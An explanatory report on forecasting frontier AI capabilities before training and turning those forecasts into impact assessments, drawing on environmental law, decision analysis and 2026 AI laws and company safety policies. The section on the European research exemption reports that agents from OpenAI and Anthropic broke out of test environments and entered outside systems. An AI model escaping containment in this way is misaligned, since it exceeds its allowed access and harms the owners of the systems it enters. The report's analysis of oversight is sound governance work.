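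The outcome in that last row is itself an estimate. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. At the bottom of that range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and the August forecast would look much more accurate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the estimate is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast in the summer of 2025.

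In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compared them with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about 20 months at four months per doubling.

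The tasks were not the same, which may explain part of that gap. But METR also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic checks do. How much an impact assessment should adjust the benchmark trend depends on the harm. A program that breaks into a computer either works or doesn't, so the trend is a fair guide. For work that depends on judgement and on dealing with other people, the trend probably considerably overstates what agents can do in practice.

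### Widening the range for a change of method

Epoch AI's scores show how much a change of method can affect a forecast. A straight line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024, extended by a year, gives a forecast of 133.0 for June 2025. The best score by then was 147.5, which was 14.5 points higher, because reasoning models had arrived in between. A line from the first reasoning models, in September 2024, to June 2025, also extended by a year, gives a forecast of 162.1 for June 2026. The actual score was 162.5.

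The same method was therefore almost exactly right in one year and badly wrong in the other. An error range based only on how closely past scores follow the line would have been too narrow in the year the method was wrong. Even Epoch AI's 90% range for the older trend, which uses data up to February 2025, gives a score of 129 to 139 for the next leading model in mid-December 2024, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that month.

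An assessor can allow for this by reporting one range that assumes present methods and another that assumes a new one. The first range should cover the developer's planned post-training and tools, and both a slow and a fast trend. For an assessment written in January 2026, a slow doubling time of 196 days and a fast one of 89 days would have given a horizon of 19 to 93 hours a year later. Allowing for a possible 2.3-fold error in the starting measurement widens the range to 8 to 213 hours. This range is uncomfortably wide, but Cotra's narrower one looked too low within two months.

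The last change of method gives a rough scale for the second range. An error of 14.5 points is about one year of progress at the present rate. The assessor can therefore estimate what the best models would be able to do a year after the planned release if the current trend continued. The planned model might be able to do the same if someone finds another improvement as large as reasoning.

We can only guess how likely that is. The index shows one clear break in about three and a half years. If breaks come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 18 months is about 35%. A rate estimated from one event could easily be several times too high or too low, but a chance near zero would be hard to defend. AI's growing part in AI research and the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 are both reasons to lean towards a higher figure.

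Progress can also slow down. Developers can't multiply their spending on reinforcement learning indefinitely, because further increases will be harder to afford once it takes up a large share of the compute. At 14 points a year, the best models would gain 21 points on the ECI in 18 months, but they would gain only 9 if progress returned to the older rate. Safeguards should match the high estimate, but claims about benefits should also consider the low one, because an assessment that assumes the fast trend will hold can overstate them.

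### Recognising an assessment that left this out

The first thing to check in an assessment is its description of the planned model. Some assessments give the pretraining compute and the forecast loss but don't mention reinforcement learning, tools or the amount of reasoning allowed per answer. Their scores apply to a model that few people will ever use. The same is true if the model had only one attempt and no tools in the supporting tests.

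If a forecast's error range is equally narrow for general knowledge and mathematics, the developer has probably ignored post-training, which affects the two very differently. A range based only on refitting the curve to the same small models also leaves out any change of method. If the forecast is by date, the reader should check which years the trend covers, because including models from before 2024 can cut the implied yearly growth to less than a quarter of what it would be without them.

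An assessment should also state the period it covers. DeepSeek improved one pretrained model for months after releasing it, and anyone can do the same with a model whose weights are public. A forecast that covers only release day omits those gains, even if a rule requires the developer to repeat the assessment after major post-training.

If the documents don't make this clear, the reader can ask the developer to test its method by forecasting the year after September 2024 using only earlier data. If its forecast for the reasoning models is off by 14 points, the method needs a wider range than one based only on its recent successes.

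## Moving from a capability forecast to an assessment of impact

Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that its next model will be able to break into a company's network. The assessor still doesn't know how many networks criminals will break into. That depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work, how many people use it and how quickly defenders respond.

An example with invented figures shows how much a model's impact depends on its safeguards, how it is released and whether defenders use it. Suppose ten million people use the model and one in 100,000 wants to attack a network, which makes 100 would-be attackers. Safeguards stop 95 of them from getting the model's help. For the other five, the model raises the chance of success from 2% to 12%, so it adds half a successful attack on average (5 × 0.10). If the developer publishes the weights, all 100 attackers can get around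 the safeguards, and the model adds ten successful attacks. If defenders also use the model to fix flaws, and this limits the attackers' chance of success to 7%, it adds five.

The ability is the same in all three cases, but the effect varies by a factor of 20. When Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partner organisations, it changed who had access but not the model's ability. The developer decides on access and safeguards, so the assessor can ask for commitments on both instead of trying to predict them. Demand and defenders' responses are harder to assess because other people control them.

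### Effects that do not depend on abilities

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight kinds of information that a developer could disclose before a large training run. Only one, the expected capability level, is a forecast of what the model will be able to do. The other seven describe the training plan, including the dates, the compute, the training data, the data centre's location and energy source, and the security measures. Belfield argues that disclosure would add little work because developers already have this information, though they may consider much of it commercially sensitive.

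An assessor can turn some of these facts into effects with simple arithmetic. For energy,

energy = (C/S) · P

- C is the planned compute.
- S is the number of operations per second that one chip achieves in practice.
- P is the power that one chip draws, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and draw 1.4 kilowatts. The run would take about 69 million chip-hours and use about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the site evaporates one litre of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, the run would also use about 97 million litres. A real assessment would use the site's own figures and add the resources used by test models and post-training.

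Each of these effects has a counterpart that does depend on abilities:

| Effect | What an assessor can estimate before training | What depends on abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | Consumption during training | Consumption in use, which grows with demand |
| Data rights | Whose works and personal data the developer will use, and on what legal basis | How much of that material the model can reproduce |
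| Labour | Numbers, pay and conditions of the people who label data and check answers | Jobs that the model changes or replaces |
| Security of the model files | Planned protection against thieves and dishonest staff | The damage that a stolen copy could do |

For the last row, a developer can describe its security exactly, but whether that security is good enough depends on what the model turns out to be able to do. Belfield notes that the highest of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, would require more vetting of staff and tighter limits on access to hardware and software. A company can't make these changes within a week of a worrying test result.

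The training plan is also evidence about the model's abilities. Belfield suggests comparing the compute, the length of the run, the size of the dataset and the expected capability level, since scaling laws imply that they should roughly match. If a developer plans to use far more compute than before but expects no new abilities, it should explain why. A dataset with many biological sequences is a reason to assess the model's biological abilities more closely.

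### Writing a conditional assessment

For effects that do depend on abilities, the assessor can write a set of "if" statements. Each one names the ability, the route by which it could cause harm, the observation that would show the model has it, and the safeguard that must then be ready. The entries below are invented examples:

| If the model can… | Route to harm | Observation | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
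| Carry out a ten-step network attack | Criminals with paid accounts attack hospitals | At least one success in 50 attempts on a simulated network, with tools | Identity checks, filters, and early access for defenders |
| Carry out a ten-step network attack | A thief copies the weights and removes the filters | The same result at any checkpoint | Stronger protection of the files before training continues |
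| Correct a beginner's mistakes in dangerous laboratory work | Someone without training makes a toxin | Beginners with the model outperform beginners with a search engine on a harmless substitute task | Filters, monitoring of accounts, and no publication of the weights |
| Handle most customer-service calls alone | Employers dismiss staff faster than they can find other work | Customers in a trial rate the model as highly as staff | Advance notice to employment services, and gradual release |
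| Do something that nobody has tested | Unknown | A loss well below that of any thoroughly tested model | Open-ended testing by specialists before staff use the model |

The network attack has two entries because different routes need different safeguards. For example, a filter on the company's service would not stop someone who has stolen the weights.

The observation has to be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it has happened. "Strong cyber abilities" is too vague. "One success in 50 attempts" is better, though 50 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. The entry should also cover inconclusive tests, such as one in which the model refuses every request. The cautious choice is to treat the condition as met until a better test shows otherwise.

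The developer then has to work backwards from the date when it would need the safeguard. If a filter takes 16 weeks to build and a checkpoint test comes six weeks before it is needed, work on the filter must start ten weeks before the test. For a short training run, that may be before training begins. Employment services and schools also need time, which is why Belfield would tell them the expected dates of a training run.

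### What environmental law does about missing information

Agencies that approve dams and pipelines have long had to assess projects with incomplete information. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) governs these assessments, and several of its methods can also be used for AI.

One approach is to assess a project before anyone makes a commitment that can't be undone. The U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), as it stood in July 2025, requires federal agencies to describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources that a proposal would involve. A dam involves one obvious commitment of this kind, but an AI model involves several. The developer can't recover the money it spends on training. It can still delete the finished model if no copy has left its control, but it can't take back published weights. The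 assessor should therefore list these steps separately and say what the developer must know before each.

NEPA also deals with effects of unknown size. If an agency doesn't know whether an effect will be significant, it must normally still write a short assessment to find out whether a full one is necessary. It has to pay for new research only if the results are essential to a reasoned choice between alternatives and the cost and delay are not unreasonable. The same test is sensible for AI, where the alternatives might be a smaller model, a dataset without biological sequences, or a later start. A developer should train more models with new random seeds if the results could change its plans, but it needn't run every experiment an assessor can think of.

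Under tiered assessment, an agency writes one broad document for a whole programme and a shorter one for each project within it. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, in a version from before December 2026, lets agencies rely on the broad document for five years unless substantial new circumstances or information arise, after which they must re-evaluate it. An AI company could similarly write one assessment of its data centres, data sources and working conditions, and a shorter one for each model. Five years would be far too long to rely on any assessment of abilities, because if METR's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would double about 14 times in that period.

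Agencies must also supplement an assessment when new facts or changes to the project may affect their decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* describes how lawsuits then tend to be about whether the new facts were important enough to require a supplement. A conditional assessment can prevent much of that argument because the developer and the assessor agree beforehand which observations are important.

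### The rule that replaced worst case analysis

The closest parallel to an "unknown" ability is a rule on incomplete information from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that oversees NEPA. The rule's 1978 version applied when an agency could not get important information because the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to get it. The agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

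CEQ dropped that requirement in 1986. It explained in the Federal Register (1986) that worst case analysis was unproductive and could breed "endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the new rule, an agency that could not get the information had to provide four things:

1. A statement that the information is incomplete or unavailable.
2. An explanation of why it matters for judging foreseeable harm.
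3. A summary of the credible scientific evidence, including responsible opposing views.
4. The agency's own evaluation of the impacts, using methods that scientists generally accept.

The agency still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on "pure conjecture". It didn't have to state a probability, though CEQ encouraged agencies to do so when they had reliable figures. Some critics said the change would weaken environmental protection. CEQ replied that the new approach was less sensational but more careful, and that it would not allow reluctant agencies to avoid discussing severe harm.

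An AI assessor can use the four items almost unchanged. Suppose every model on the ladder scores no better than chance on a chemistry test. The developer would state that it has no forecast, explain which harms depend on the model's chemistry ability, summarise the evidence from related skills and the forecast loss, and give its own judgement alongside those of experts who disagree.

The requirement for credible evidence is harder to transfer to AI. There was some evidence beforehand that Mythos Preview could attack browsers, since the previous model had succeeded twice. But a developer could dismiss an ability as conjecture if smaller models showed no sign of it, and no method of forecasting dangerous abilities is generally accepted yet. A federal appeals court offered a useful standard in 1973, in a case about the government's programme to develop a new type of nuclear reactor. It held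 that an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable", but can't refuse to write an assessment just because doing so involves some forecasting. For AI, a forecast that a model's loss will be far below that of any model evaluators have tested should count as evidence.

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) no longer has regulations that bind agencies to any of this. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed on 8 January 2026 that all of them had been removed, after an interim rule of February 2025. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order that CEQ's authority rested on, and agencies have since written their own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies' judgement in NEPA cases. NEPA is still law, but Congress has just changed it. On 3 December 2026 the president signed what CBS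 News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* calls the biggest overhaul of permitting in decades. The bill as introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), had sections on levels of review, programme-wide documents and lawsuits, so the older wording needs checking against the new act.

NEPA covers actions by federal agencies, and a private company's training run is not normally one, so for AI these methods are examples of good practice, not legal duties. NEPA is also purely procedural, so an agency that has properly considered a harm may still go ahead. A conditional assessment goes further because it commits the developer to having a safeguard ready. Under NEPA, a public agency is responsible for the assessment, while an AI developer often assesses its own project.

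### Who decides what counts as an impact

Researchers who study algorithmic impact assessments have criticised this kind of self-assessment for years. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute wanted public agencies to assess their own software but did not think that was enough. They also wanted outside researchers to have access, the public to be notified and able to comment before an agency acquires a system, and affected people to have a way to challenge a poor assessment.

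*Assembling Accountability* (Moss et al., 2021) distinguishes impacts from harms. A harm is what happens to people, while an impact is a measurable stand-in that assessors choose. Their choice can leave out some harms. For example, an AI developer might count how often its model refuses questions about poisons, which is easy, but not measure what happens to the people whose work the model replaces.

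*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) explains why a law can't simply remove this discretion. Only the company knows enough about its project to assess it, so regulators depend on its cooperation. The company's wish to make money and avoid liability will influence what it writes. Selbst therefore doubts that assessments will at first do much to get companies to reduce harm early. But regulators can learn from even imperfect documents what companies knew and how they made decisions.

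Another reply to the critics is that a developer can draft an assessment without having the final say over it. NEPA lets a project's sponsor write the document under an agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for its contents. This arrangement remains contentious. *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to senators from scholars of environmental law, lists "Letting Developers Define the Question" among the new act's twelve most harmful provisions.

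For an AI model, outsiders should be able to add to the list an ability or a way the model could cause harm, and the developer should have to answer each addition in writing. This works well for an ability such as hacking, where an independent tester can check the observation. It works less well for lost jobs or weaker privacy, and the critics are still largely right about those effects, because no single test can settle the question and the people affected may not know that a model is being planned.

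### When preparing a safeguard is worth the cost

Suppose that preparing a safeguard costs 10 units, and that lacking it when the ability appears costs 200. If the ability appears with probability p, doing nothing has an expected cost of 200p. Preparing is cheaper when

200p > 10, or p > 5%

This assumes that the safeguard works perfectly. If it prevents only half the damage, the threshold rises to 10%. The result also depends on whose costs count. If the developer would bear only 20 of the 200 units and the public the rest, preparing saves the developer money only if the probability exceeds 50%. The developer can therefore calculate correctly that preparing isn't worth the expense to itself, even when it would reduce total costs.

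A developer would need to train 59 models with the same recipe, and find the ability in none of them, to be 95% confident that the chance of it appearing is below a threshold of 5%. Almost nobody will have that evidence, so the assessor usually has to work with an uncertain probability.

If the developer must decide now whether to prepare, only the average probability matters. If two equally credible experts put the probability at 1% and 15%, the average is 8%, so the developer should prepare. The average can be far from the most likely value. If there is a 90% chance that the true probability is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 60%, the average is 6.9%, and the developer should still prepare. An assessment that reported only the most likely value, 1%, would lead to the wrong decision.

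Sometimes nobody can say how much weight each expert deserves. Preparing for the worst figure in the range would then mean preparing for almost everything, which is similar to the problem CEQ had with worst case analysis. The developer can instead compare the regret of each choice, meaning how much more it would lose in expectation than with the better choice. If it prepares and the true figure is 1%, it loses 8 units more than if it had done nothing (10 − 2). If it does nothing and the figure is 15%, it loses 20 units more than if it had prepared (30 − 10). Preparing has the smaller maximum regret. With these costs, that is true whenever the midpoint of the range is above 5%.

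Uncertainty matters more when the developer can learn something before deciding. If a test could show which expert is right, the developer would prepare only in the 15% case, and its expected cost would fall from 10 units to 6. The test is therefore worth up to 4 units if the result arrives in time.

The developer can also prepare in stages. Suppose it spends 3 units now on design, and 8 more if a checkpoint test detects the ability. The test catches the ability 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. The expected costs are:

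| Probability of the ability | Do nothing | Prepare fully now | Prepare in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 8 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 8% | 16 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 30 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 60 | 10 | 16.9 |

Staged preparation is cheapest for any probability between about 2% and 15%, so the developer doesn't have to settle the experts' disagreement. Above 15%, the developer should prepare fully before training, because the test misses one in five cases and those misses become too expensive.

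The figure of 200 is also uncertain. If there is a 10% chance that the damage would be 2,000 units instead, the average damage is 380 and the threshold for full preparation falls to 2.6%. Such losses can be estimated even without a past disaster to learn from. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks.

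Judging abilities one at a time can also make preparation look less worthwhile than it is. Suppose an assessment lists 20 dangerous abilities, each with a 4% chance of appearing. None reaches the 5% threshold alone, but if they are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one will appear. A filter for chemistry questions would help with only one of these abilities, while better protection of the model's weights against theft would help with all 20, so the developer should compare the cost of that protection with the combined risk from all of them.

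## What laws and company policies require at each stage

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires developers to forecast a particular model's capabilities before training it. The laws mostly require developers to measure how much compute they use, assess models before release, and publish descriptions of their own safety procedures. Company policies go further in some respects, but companies can change them.

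An assessor can sort these rules by whether they require a forecast, a measurement or only a document. A forecast, such as "the next model will complete 10 to 25 of 50 attacks," concerns a model or use that doesn't exist yet, so it can turn out wrong. A measurement, such as "this model completed 4 of 50 attacks," is a result from an existing model. A document describes plans or procedures, such as "we test every model for hacking skills," and a developer can write one without knowing anything about the model.

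### Which rules apply in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply, and its safety chapter covers the most powerful models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

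The United States has no comparable federal law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Because companies know the technology best, they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks their claims. The law responds to a version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which acting early could entrench ineffective rules and acting late could leave the public exposed. California therefore collects evidence first, to inform later laws.

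Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July. OpenAI has two policies, the voluntary Preparedness Framework and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the European Code. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI added guidelines for training runs in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and described its safeguards from research to release in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

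The laws resemble the company policies because lawmakers borrowed from those policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act.

| Stage | Rule | What the developer must do | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | AI Act | Notify the Commission on learning that training will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Forecast of compute only | In force |
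| Before training | European Code | Estimate when its models will reach a higher risk tier | Forecast | Voluntary |
| Before training, if it involves personal data | GDPR, Article 35 | Assess the planned use of the data if the risk is high | Forecast | In force |
| During training | European Code | Run lighter tests at chosen points | Measurement | Voluntary |
| During training | OpenAI's September guidelines | Write a safety case before reinforcement learning starts or continues | Document, with measurements as evidence | Voluntary, still developing |
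| Internal deployment | SB 53 | Send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use | Document | In force |
| Internal deployment | Anthropic's policy | Publish an analysis of a model that poses significantly more risk | Measurement | Voluntary |
| Release | European Code | Complete a full assessment and report it to the Commission | Measurement | Voluntary |
| Release | SB 53 | Publish a report on the model | Document | In force |
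| Before a government system enters service | Canada's directive | Score the system's likely impact | Forecast | In force for federal departments |
| After release | SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Document | From 2028 |
| Any stage | Anthropic's AI-research threshold | Act on observed or expected acceleration | Forecast or measurement | Voluntary |

### Before training

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning harm that could spread widely across the Union, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the developer chooses both numbers, it can make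 this estimate before training, as the Commission expects in its guidelines.

This legal duty requires developers to forecast only training compute, which is the easiest thing to forecast. Models trained with the same compute can differ in ability, as Chinchilla and Gopher did, so the notification gives the Commission only a rough idea of what the model will do. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute. That argument would need evidence about the model's abilities, so a developer that wanted to settle the question before training would have to forecast them.

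The Code comes closer to requiring what an impact assessment needs. Signatories define tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model is in tier 2 for cyberattacks if it removes bottlenecks for small organisations, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is in tier 3 if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A company whose best model is in tier 2 would have to estimate when it will have one in tier 3.

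This is a forecast of abilities, but it covers the company's future models in general, so a company could estimate "between 2027 and 2029" without saying whether the model it is about to train will cross the threshold. Outsiders may also be unable to check the forecast, because companies can publish a summary of their framework instead of the full text. OpenAI's published framework describes the tiers but gives no dates.

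Two older rules show what lawmakers can require when they know what a system is for. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, an organisation must assess a high-risk use of personal data before starting it. The assessment must describe the use and its purpose, judge whether the use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and list the safeguards. If the risk would still be high, the organisation must consult the data-protection authority, which normally has up to eight weeks to reply and can extend that by six.

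Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that places a planned system in one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must publish the assessment results before the system enters service and update them when the system's function or scope changes.

Both rules require a forecast of effects and depend on a stated purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. Article 35 will often apply to a model's training data, because developers collect text about millions of people. A company could therefore carefully assess how training affects those people without forecasting whether the model will be able to attack a hospital.

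### During training

Signatories of the Code agree to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose these points and may define them by compute, time or stage of development. The tests measure a checkpoint that already exists. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, early company policies also typically provided for tests during training and both before and after deployment.

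OpenAI's framework defines this duty narrowly. The company "may from time to time" run lighter tests, and the framework's two examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and a reason to think that a model's risks have changed, neither of which is a stage of training.

OpenAI's September guidelines are more demanding. They call for structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and ideally for a full safety case. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the procedure:

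1. The training team writes the case. It covers how the team will avoid training bad behaviour into the model, how it will contain the model, and how it will monitor it.
2. Someone else writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk.
3. The training team replies to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
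5. If a new finding could invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case, and this counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

The written dissent is the most useful part for an impact assessment, because a team that wants to train a model has little reason to look for flaws in its own argument. The dissent resembles the summary of opposing views that American environmental rules once required. The vetoes also help, but less than they would if the reviewers' judgments were independent. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. But these reviewers read the same case and work for the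 same company, so they are likely to miss the same flaws.

The guidelines apply later than the phrase "before training" suggests, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. The team can test that model before writing the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. A safety case for a training run is harder to make because the run changes the model the team tested.

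None of the requirements in 卜's account calls for a forecast of the abilities the training run will add to the model. The team could make one by fitting a curve to results from the early part of the run, as researchers have done for mathematics problems, and adding tests of dangerous skills. Without a forecast, reviewers can judge whether the team has taken reasonable care, but not whether its safeguards will suit the finished model.

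OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. In September it was still writing a framework to formalise the guidelines, so an assessor should ask which steps the company followed for a given run.

### At internal deployment

SB 53 requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they assess catastrophic risks from their own use of a model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law doesn't specify any tests, so the information the state receives depends on what each developer decided to measure.

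A quarterly schedule is also slow compared with recent releases. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and that period could fall entirely between two summaries.

Anthropic's own policy sets a shorter limit. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misaligned behaviour or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. The 30 days do not start when staff get access, so Anthropic can use the model first and publish afterwards. Its regular Risk Reports must also cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a separate review before internal deployment. It also lists, as a limitation of its analysis, the possibility that abilities might change suddenly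 with scale.

In November 2026 OpenAI set a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Both take place before the company widens access, which makes them more useful than a report on a model that staff already use. Because they come after training, they can use measurements of the actual model, but they can't stop the company from creating a model it is unable to use safely.

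Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case for large-scale internal use once a model reaches certain levels of skill in AI research. The company also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. To set these thresholds correctly, the company has to estimate how much a model could improve between tests, so the rule relies on a forecast as well as a test score.

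### The European research exemption

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that European law therefore doesn't apply to a model before release. The Next Web reported their view in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and entered outside systems. On this reading, a company that tests an unreleased model has no obligations to the Commission over that test, even if the test goes wrong.

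The Act's text gives some support to the opposite view, because the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that enters a real company's network is acting in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't fit an accidental escape.

A stronger reply is that the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with the main pretraining run. If the exemption covered everything before release, the duty to assess risks from development would apply to very little. The reply works best for a model that the company later releases, because the Commission can then ask what the company did during training.

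The EU AI Act applies less clearly to a model that never reaches the market. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses. The greatest uncertainty therefore concerns powerful models that a company keeps for its own research. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, an assessor shouldn't assume that European law requires an assessment of such a model.

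### At release

The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the European market. The developer identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends the results to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find suitable ones.

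OpenAI's framework adds two practices that an assessor could copy. OpenAI treats the best test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better prompts or tools. When it accepts a model's risks, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting them would no longer hold. This record is a small conditional assessment, although OpenAI writes it after training.

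Measuring a finished model still involves some judgement. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence that it had, because it couldn't rule out the possibility.

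Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and publish a safety framework with thresholds it chooses itself. The law requires these documents but sets no minimum score.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company promises in its framework to forecast the abilities of each planned model and then doesn't, the state can fine it up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company could avoid the risk of a fine by never making the promise, or by changing the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

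According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53, has a top tier for cyberattacks defined much like the Critical level, but it includes no promise to halt development. Under that framework, OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable.

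### After release

The state laws focus on incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Incident reports record actual harm or near misses, so they are the best evidence for checking an earlier forecast, provided the developer wrote it down.

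Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it is harder to judge whether those were the right tests. Because the audits are yearly, the public will have used many models for months before an audit covers them.

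Assessments also have to stay current. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and reviews its framework at least once a year. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's policy contains the clearest case of a company acting on a forecast of its own progress. The company meets the policy's threshold for automating AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably in part because of automation.

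The second way requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be twice the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly have caused much of the increase. And the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

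Doubling the rate means achieving two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the rate, because progress doesn't always increase in proportion to the work done.

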